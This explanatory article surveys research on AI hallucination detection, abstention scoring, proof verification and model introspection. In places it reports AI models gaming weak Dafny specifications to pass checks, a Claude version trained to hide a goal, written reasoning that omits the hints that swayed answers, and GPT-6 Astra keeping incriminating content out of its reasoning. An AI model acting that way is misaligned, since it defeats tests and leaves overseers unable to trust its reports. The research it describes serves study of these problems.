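Software can check an answer without a rule or a source by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. Invented details should vary more between answers than facts the model learned in training. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) tested this idea on 238 Wikipedia-style passages that GPT-3 had written, mostly about people. Human annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences at least partly wrong. GPT-3 then wrote 20 more versions of each passage, and another model checked whether each version supported each sentence of the original. The method treated a sentence as more likely to be wrong when it had less support.

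This check scored 93.4 on a standard measure of how well a method finds false sentences, compared with 73.0 for random guessing and 87.5 for the best method based on GPT-3's own word probabilities. Evidence worked better for judging whole passages: when Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 versions with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the scores' correlation with human judgements rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

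Comparing a model's answers with one another cannot expose an error that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models trivia and science questions and picked out the wrong answers that stayed the same across 15 further samples. They then measured how often a detector based on agreement rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one. Guessing would give 50%. The detector scored 82% to 92% on errors that varied, but only 36% to 54% on consistent ones.

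Better models will not necessarily solve this. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made fewer varying errors, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. Different models tend to make different mistakes, though. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues therefore improved detection by training a classifier on a second model's internal activity as it processed the first model's answer. These models all date from 2024, so newer models' errors may overlap more or less.

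### A second model as reviewer

The way reviewers divide the work can matter as much as the model they use. OSVerify, a system for checking mathematical arguments in ordinary language, has one agent propose possible errors and another decide whether each is real, on the assumption that errors are easier to confirm than to find. Its developers compared it with simpler methods, using the same open model from OpenAI and allowing each method to reject at most 5% of correct solutions. The table comes from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, whose author worked on the project.

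| Invalid solutions rejected | Putnam competition problems | Hard2Verify | First Proof research problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model judges | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 judgements | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained second agent | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A score of 0% means the judge could stay within the limit only by accepting everything. The trained version rejected more invalid solutions on two of the three tests, so part of its improvement came from training and part from scaffolding. It still accepted more than a third of the invalid answers to research problems.

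Leading models can also miss errors in a full-length paper. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong in twelve rounds of review of a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, an old problem in number theory. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found an error. It also found mistakes in 11 preprints that OpenAI's review had passed, although the preprints' main conclusions survived. The system's developers reported these individual successes, which don't show how many errors OSVerify missed.

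### Checking legal citations

Court filings are a practical test of evidence-based checking. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) counts more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations and introduces a benchmark for systems that might catch them. Of its 1,300 excerpts, 1,000 come from appeal briefs filed before 2022, and half of those contain errors planted by the researchers. The other 300 are language models' statements of what a case decided, checked by hand.

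The benchmark covers five kinds of error: a case that doesn't exist, a case name that belongs to a different citation, a wrong page reference, a quotation with a word or two replaced by synonyms, and a misstatement of what the court decided. The researchers built an agent that could take up to 30 steps per excerpt to search a free database of court opinions and the web, read what it found, and keep a running record of each citation. They also tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code with similar tools.

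| | Errors found | Flags that were real errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5, search agent | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, search agent | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 62.8% | 76.1% |

Claude Code and four of the five models in the researchers' agent found more than 80% of non-existent cases and mismatched names. The exception was Qwen3-8B, a small model. None reliably found wrong page references, and even GPT-5 caught only 52.8%. The models differed more in how well they checked the wording and meaning of cases. GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misstated decisions, while weaker models caught around half.

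Page references are hard to check partly because the evidence is often unavailable. Page numbers for many cases appear only in the commercial databases Westlaw and LexisNexis, and 19.9% of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. Missing records can also cause false alarms. Of 132 genuine citations that the free database could not find, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% as errors, while GPT-5, which more often searched elsewhere, flagged 25.0%.

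Lawyers would probably see a larger proportion of false alarms than the benchmark suggests, because half of the altered brief excerpts contain an error, and errors are much rarer in most real briefs. The checkers can still be useful to someone who reviews the flags. The agents found more than ten citation mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs.

GPT-5's agent ran out of steps on 29.5% of excerpts and looked up the same citation more than once on 39.7%. Liu and colleagues attribute 36.7% of the missed errors they examined to the step limit, so a higher limit or fewer repeated lookups could improve the results without a better model.

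### Proofs that a computer can check

The strongest results come from mathematics. In the proof assistant Lean, an author writes every definition, statement and step in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows. A model can attempt a proof any number of times, because the kernel rejects every failed attempt.

Ordinary written proofs have no such protection. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), Google DeepMind graded 200 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and reported that only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct". When OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, about half were unverified. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen.

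OpenAI had released Lean proofs for all ten of the open problems it announced in August, including a proof that a non-sofic group, a long-sought object in algebra, exists. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. The release had no conventional paper, only Lean code and a four-page note (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The code runs to about 17 million lines, and written versions of the argument exceeded 250,000 pages.

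The Lean community confirmed the proof the next day. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relates its checks to four questions from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. Does the Lean statement mean the same as the original hypothesis? Does the code compile? Is the theorem it proves really the one announced? And could the proof depend on a bug in the kernel? Programs can do most of the checking for compilation and proof, but people must decide whether the formal statement expresses what mathematicians meant.

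That task is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because its statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, takes only a few lines. The statement is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at the negative even numbers. A mathematician can read this and the definitions behind it without reading the 17 million lines of proof. Understanding why the hypothesis is true will take much longer, since the checks establish only that it is true.

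Other statements are harder to translate. In September 2026, OpenAI released a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow with an external force. Critics disputed whether its formal statement matched the informal problem. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems, rejected a formal version of Vaught's conjecture because it followed trivially from the continuum hypothesis. The conjecture says that the number of countable models of a theory is either countable or as large as the set of real numbers. The continuum hypothesis says that no size lies between those two, so assuming it makes the formal statement true without addressing the real question.

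Sometimes the original problem is vaguely worded. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes an early AI proof that settled one reading of the problem when no one was sure which reading Erdős had intended. A later proof resolved it. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) adds that a proof assistant cannot establish that a result is new.

A model under training can also exploit a badly written specification. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts a list but formally requires only that the output be in order. A function that always returns an empty list would pass. In an MIT thesis, Tan found this kind of behaviour in models trained to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The models' score rose from 2.2% to 58.1% during training, but some of their programs satisfied weak specifications without doing the intended job. After Tan removed vulnerable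 tasks and let the models revise their work, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

Writing a good specification can take experts a long time. Tan cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalise a difficult modern theorem in Lean. A team of mathematicians needed a month just to translate the statement of its key intermediate result.

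## Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A model can avoid a wrong answer without any checker by saying it doesn't know, which researchers call abstention. A model hallucinates a fact only when it lacks the fact and answers anyway. Search and better training data supply missing facts, but they don't determine what the model does when a fact is still missing.

Search can reduce a model's errors without stopping it from guessing. If a model can answer 60 of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on the other 40, search that supplies 30 of the missing facts still leaves it guessing wrongly on 10. A model that can answer the same 60 and abstains on the rest makes no errors, even without search. Some questions also have no answer to find, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public. And a model that decides when to search must first recognise that it needs to, which GPT-5 did not always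 do in Kale's test.

In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know. The paper, a 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in 2026, attributes such answers to pre-training, which makes some errors statistically unavoidable, and to the usual way of scoring models, which rewards guessing. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

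### Why pre-training leads to errors

Anyone can use a language model to judge statements by accepting those to which it gives a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a model judges badly in this way, it must also write false statements.

Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible but false ones, with |*V*| and |*E*| as their sizes. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Half of the test statements come from error-free training text, and half are false statements picked at random. The main bound is:

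err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here err is the chance that a statement the model writes is false, and err_iiv is the share of test statements it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The last term, δ, measures one kind of calibration, the difference between how often statements above the cut-off occur in the training text and in the model's output. Pre-training tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict text better by rescaling its probabilities.

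Both kinds of mistake the judge can make lead to false output. If it accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability of more than 1/|*E*|. The statement makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so the model writes it more than twice as often as it appears there. If the judge rejects valid statements, the model has given them too little probability. A calibrated model still produces low-probability statements about as often as they occur in real text. When there are far fewer valid statements than false ones, most of this low-probability output must be false.

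A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |*V*|/|*E*|, the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones, is about 0.5%. If the judge is wrong on 10% of the test, at least 19.5% minus δ of the model's answers will be false. This holds even though the training text contains no errors and may include many examples of people saying "I don't know".

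### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them. Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many such facts a model has missed. The share of observations that have occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people the text never covered. A calibrated model still gives dates for these people about as often as the training text would, and nearly all of those dates are wrong.

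Such a model should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions, apart from small corrections, including δ and a term that shrinks as the training data grows. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated method can come close to this minimum. They cite later experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the relationship.

The same reasoning explains why models rarely get national capitals wrong, since training text mentions them many times. It explains less well why models often invent citations, because publications also tend to appear repeatedly, in reference lists, on CVs and on authors' web pages. Kalai and colleagues reply that the bound is only a minimum and that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. On this view, some hallucinations come from how the model stores what it has read, just as some letter-counting errors come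 from how it receives words.

The bound does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, although it would predict text very poorly. Post-training can therefore reduce errors by moving the model's answers away from the text it was trained to predict.

### How scoring rewards guesses

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could earn 5 or 6.

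Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the other 63.2%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that developers who choose models and training methods by such scores end up favouring models that guess. They show that this incentive exists, but they did not train models under different scoring rules to measure its effect. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though the model's caution lowered its SimpleQA accuracy, so the incentive doesn't always determine which models developers release.

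### Making wrong answers cost something

A test can discourage guessing by subtracting points for errors. Suppose a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold *t*. The test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is:

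*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is positive only when the model's confidence, *p*, is greater than the threshold, *t*. At 60% confidence and a threshold of 0.75, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At a threshold of 0.5, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

Exams for people have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which states the penalty in the question itself so that the model can adjust to it. The same questions can also measure plain accuracy if the model is told that errors carry no penalty and that it should make its best guess. With that instruction, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. It had scored lower under ordinary grading because it left more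 questions unanswered, not because it was less able to answer them.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how certain they need an answer to be. A model could learn to be careful only when the prompt mentions a penalty, and keep guessing in ordinary conversations. Leaving penalties unstated also usefully tests whether a model treats a wrong weight limit for a lift as more serious than a wrong acronym. Sorting replies into right, wrong and blank leaves no place for an answer such as "I would guess 1987", which may be the most helpful reply.

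A stated threshold also helps only if the model can judge its own chances of being right. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. The models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points for wrong answers, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by leaving every question blank.

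### Measuring how often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark that penalises errors. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it, the original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. Models have no tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. Another model then sorts the answers into correct (*c*), partly correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*a*). From these come three measures:

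- Accuracy = *c*/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*)
- Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. A rate of 70% therefore does not mean that 70% of the model's answers are wrong.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort tied for the highest accuracy, with 39% of questions correct. It gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, which is its hallucination rate. Those wrong answers made up about 49% of the whole test, so its net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong) was about −10. Claude Opus 4.1 answered 36% correctly but guessed less often, and its net score of 4.8 was the highest of 36 models. Only three models scored above zero, the score a model would get by refusing every question.

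By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led on accuracy with 67.2%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). It attempted 93.4% of the questions and gave wrong answers to about 24% of the test. That is half of GPT-5's share, but most of the improvement came from higher accuracy. When Fable 5.1 did not get a question right, it still gave a wrong answer 72.6% of the time (its hallucination rate).

Comparing Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, shows how a model can gain accuracy by guessing more. Fable 5 answered 65.4% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 63.6%, which means it answered about 22.0% of all the questions wrongly. Fable 5.1 gained 1.8 percentage points in right answers and about 1.8 in wrong ones, so their net scores were level. If each wrong answer lost three points instead of one, both models would score below zero, and Fable 5.1 would score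 lower than Fable 5.

The hallucination rate can also rise without the model becoming less careful. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong, and leaves 30 blank, for a rate of 25% (10/40). If it then learns the answers to 20 of the blanks, it still makes 10 errors, but its rate doubles to 50% (10/20) because fewer blanks remain. A model that knows little can also have a very low rate. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis board was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates about one billion weights.

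In October 2026, Artificial Analysis updated its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark to v1.1, removing questions that had become too easy, so scores on the new version are not comparable with earlier ones. On 1 November, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model listed, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were not among the listed leaders on any of the three measures.

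These scores imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Fable 5.1 got about 68% right and 22% wrong. Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Argon's low rate also came with fewer right answers. Its net score was no higher than Fable 5.1's 46, so it got at most about 49% of the questions right.

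### What training changed

Every model in this benchmark gets the same instruction to answer only when confident, and none can search. The gap between Argon's 4% and the roughly 69% implied by Fable 5.1's scores must therefore come mainly from how the companies built their models. The lowest rates have also fallen. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that the lowest rate was 17%, for Grok 4.20.

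The trend has varied by company. According to *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* in The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the benchmark than Opus 4.8, but it answered more often when unsure, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

Benchmark scores cannot show which part of training made a model more cautious, and OpenAI has described its changes only in broad terms. It attributes Astra to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says similar training methods brought Astra's gains in factuality to two cheaper models. OpenAI does not say in either statement, for example, whether it penalised wrong answers more heavily than blanks.

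OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark may not test guesses about the world at all, and its changing results also make it hard to use as evidence. On launch day, the company lowered the published hallucination rate for Astra from 4.2% to 2% and for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). It kept changing the figures afterwards.

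### What prompts and thresholds achieved

Kalai and colleagues' experiment also shows how much scaffolding can do without changing the weights. On SimpleQA, they tried adding a sentence to the prompt stating how the test would treat errors. They also tried a consistency check, in which the model answered twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, the software returned the first answer, and otherwise it returned "I don't know". The table gives the net score out of 100 when an error loses as many points as a right answer gains.

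| Net score on SimpleQA | No addition | Penalty stated | Consistency check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Adding one instruction that stated the penalty raised the scores by 3 to 20 points, and the consistency check raised them by 7 to 23 points. For every model except Gemini 3 Pro, combining the two raised the scores by less than the sum of their separate gains, so they must have prevented many of the same errors.

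The check made the models much less likely to give a wrong answer, but it also discarded some right ones. Without a stated penalty, it cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% and right answers from 71% to 61%. Both models would therefore score lower on a test that counts only right answers. The check also requires three model calls per question, and it misses errors that the model makes every time, like those that Tan, Sun and colleagues studied.

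Changing the prompt can also show how many correct answers a model misses by being cautious. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37% of the questions correctly under ordinary instructions and 46% when told that errors carried no penalty and it should always guess. Under ordinary instructions, it had therefore withheld, or failed to work out, correct answers to about 9% of the questions. A user who can easily check an answer might prefer that the model guess.

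When a model is uncertain, the software could run a search instead of returning "I don't know". Jackson and colleagues suggest that this approach may suit models that answer relatively few questions correctly but rarely guess, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which had an accuracy of only 16% but a hallucination rate of 26%. They did not test the idea, and it would help only when the model recognises its uncertainty. Always searching, as Kale's fixed procedure did, avoids that problem but takes extra time and money on questions the model could have answered from memory.

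## What models can report about themselves

To abstain at the right times, a model must indicate what it knows, which is one kind of self-report. Users also ask models how they reached an answer, why they preferred one option to another, and whether they really ran the tests. Models usually reply fluently, but they can do so whether or not they have access to the fact in question.

### What counts as introspection

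Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes two internal paths that it uses in parallel. One estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit. If the sum is in the low or middle nineties and ends in 5, it must be 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

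The tracing method captures only part of what happens inside the model, so it may have missed some of the computation. Still, Claude's account did not match the route the researchers found. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, and to add through training that rewarded correct predictions regardless of method.

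A model's report about its own knowledge, reasoning or actions is introspection if it is accurate because it draws on those states. Claude's account of its sum was inaccurate, but an accurate report can also fail to be introspection. A model may correctly call itself a transformer because its training data included that fact. It may also read its own strange replies earlier in the conversation and work out that someone has talked it out of its rules, but any other reader could do the same.

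Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, turns these distinctions into four requirements. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the internal state, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The state must not influence the report through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must register the fact about its state before putting it into words. A model could fail this last requirement if researchers stimulate it so that it tends to write "love" and then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and complete the sentence with "love" only because that word has become likely. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that any model meets this requirement.

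Claude's account of how it added the numbers was not necessarily dishonest, because the model may have had no access to its real method. But a model can also withhold information it has. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, and the model was reluctant to reveal it when asked, although researchers found traces of the goal in its internal activity. Training a model to be honest could help in the second case, but in the first it could at most teach the model to say that it doesn't know how it added the numbers.

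### Models that predict their own behaviour

If a model has special access to itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model that has studied it. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) tested this by asking a model about imaginary requests, such as what the second character of its output would be if it were given a certain sentence to complete. The model had to answer without written reasoning. The researchers then gave it the real request in a separate conversation and compared its output with the prediction.

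Without special training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on 30,000 examples each of their own behaviour. They also trained each model on the other's behaviour, and tested all of them on datasets not used in training.

| Correct predictions | By Llama 70B | By GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Of Llama 70B's behaviour | 48.5% | 31.8% |
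| Of GPT-4o's behaviour | 36.6% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model could. GPT-4o was the more capable of the two, so general ability does not explain why it predicted Llama less accurately than Llama predicted itself. More examples would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, even though this extra training included no questions about GPT-4o itself.

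Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally simulates its answer and then reports the property it was asked about. That would explain why the method failed for longer outputs. The models could not usefully predict the main character of a story they would write, or whether their review of a film would be positive. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama's predictions about itself were 74.5% accurate, and GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were 76.5% accurate.

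The advantage therefore appeared where it is least useful, since anyone who wants to know the second character of a short answer can run the model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Song and colleagues found no advantage when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's replies matched the probabilities it assigned to those sentences no better than they matched the probabilities other models assigned.

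### Inserting a concept into a model

Lindsey's 2025 experiment tests introspection more directly by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes in each layer as it processes text. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations for the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same request about other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to Claude's activations while the model answered a prompt with no mention of bread. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

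A trial counted as a success only if Claude said that it detected a thought, named the right concept, announced the detection before writing the word, and stayed coherent. Claude Opus 4.1 met all four conditions in about 20% of trials at the pattern strength and layer that worked best. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an inserted pattern, although with that many trials its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The inserted patterns also did not make it say yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

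Most trials failed, some in odd ways. In one trial with "ocean" as the inserted concept, the reply was a denial that the model had detected any injected thought, followed by "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The result depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the inserted concept. Some successful replies included descriptions of emotions or sensations, but the experiment could not test whether these were true.

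In another experiment, Lindsey wrote the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, then asked Claude about it. Claude normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also inserted the activation pattern for "bread" before that point, Claude wrongly accepted the word as intended. Its account therefore drew on its earlier activations as well as the visible text.

### Replications and rival explanations

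Other researchers have repeated the experiment on models with public weights. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two of the largest such models with 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used 500 concepts and focused on Google's Gemma 3 27B. The table shows the first study's results at the best layer for each measure, and the second study's results at one setting. The inserted patterns differed in strength, so the rows do not rank the models.

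| | Reported an insertion | Reported it and named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal weakened | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The last row comes from removing an internal pattern that leads Gemma to refuse requests. Detection may have risen so much because post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which also suppresses correct reports of an insertion. Adding one small trained component to the model raised detection even more, by 75 points on concepts outside its training set, without increasing false alarms.

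Post-training also seems to create the ability to detect insertions. Before post-training, Gemma reported an insertion about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The public versions of Olmo 3.1 show that the model learned to tell the two kinds of trial apart when it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers, not during the earlier supervised fine-tuning on good answers. The training on pairs covered ordinary subjects, and no single subject was necessary for the effect.

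One objection is that an inserted pattern may just make a model more likely to say yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this in small models. Across 40 settings, insertions made the models more likely to answer yes, almost equally for the question about injected thoughts and for factual questions whose correct answer was no. The larger models do better on this test, but not perfectly. At one of the settings where Qwen3-235B's detection looked most convincing, the model also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. At many other layers, it was as likely to report an insertion in a different model as in itself.

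Models also often report that a concept has been inserted without being able to name it. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then make up what it is. They compare this to an influential theory of human introspection, on which people notice that something has happened in their minds but invent the explanation afterwards.

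A test that does not ask a yes-or-no question avoids the first objection. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) inserted a concept at one of ten marked places in a text and asked three small models to name the place or answer "none". The models chose the right place in 44% to 66% of trials, versus 10% by guessing. Inserting random patterns of the same size did not produce this result. But Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in an earlier round, and the models also named a place in 11% to 37% of trials with no insertion.

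Zou and colleagues also found one small group of components that influences whether the model reports a change at all, and another that influences which location it names. Suppressing the first group made the model answer "none" more often, even when the second group still carried the location. A model can therefore hold information about its own state that doesn't appear in its answer.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a deeper objection. In the original experiment, "someone has changed my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. The researchers added trials in which the prompt, rather than a change to the activations, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often classified these as changes to their activations, even when instructed to tell the two apart. Their reports seem to be triggered by anything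 unusual, including unusual text.

Researchers disagree about whether a model that detects a change in its own activations is introspecting. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its states as its own. A simple program could correctly print "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold, without monitoring itself in that sense. Zou and colleagues count detecting an unusual internal change as introspection if the report depends on the change through an internal route and does more than translate it directly into words. For someone who wants to rely on a model's account, this dispute matters less than the results. A model that reports something unusual after being told this might happen is still far from explaining why it recommended one medicine over another.

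Prompts do not reliably improve models' reports about themselves. *Latent Introspection* (2026) gave models a background document on introspection before testing whether they could detect an insertion. The document helped Qwen-32B but cut Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

### Written reasoning that omits the reason

Models that reason before answering seem to offer a way around this problem, because a user or developer can read the steps. But those steps may not be faithful, meaning that they may not reflect what produced the answer.

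In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with cues that pushed them towards wrong answers. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was A. In another, the user suggested an answer. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, but the models' explanations typically gave other reasons for the wrong answer and left out the cue.

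Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured one option. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. In these cases, the written reasoning mentioned the hint on average only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

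These experiments don't show why the models didn't mention the hint. They may have been unable to detect its influence, or training may have taught them to write reasoning that looks independent. But the method gives developers a practical alternative to asking a model what influenced its answer. They can change one part of the input, run the model again and see whether the answer changes.

Anthropic's tracing work includes examples of both faithful and unfaithful reasoning. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the steps it wrote matched its internal computation. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it reported doing a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, writing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

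Written steps are better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model needs them to get there. Even the leading models cannot multiply two five-digit numbers without writing out steps, so when one succeeds without a tool, at least some of those steps must have contributed to the answer. But a model can use a hint without writing any steps or mentioning the hint. Written reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can control the content of its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

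### When a probe does better than the model's answer

Researchers can also read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, without asking it anything. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from these numbers. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5 models whether possible answers to planning puzzles were valid. They also trained a probe to make the same judgement from the models' activations.

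The probes were right 66% of the time on average, and the models' own judgements were right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. The study reports how often both were wrong and how often only the probe was right. Combined with the averages, these figures also give how often both were right and how often only the model was right.

| Share of all judgements | Model right | Model wrong |
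|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 34% | 32% |
| Probe wrong | 16% | 18% |

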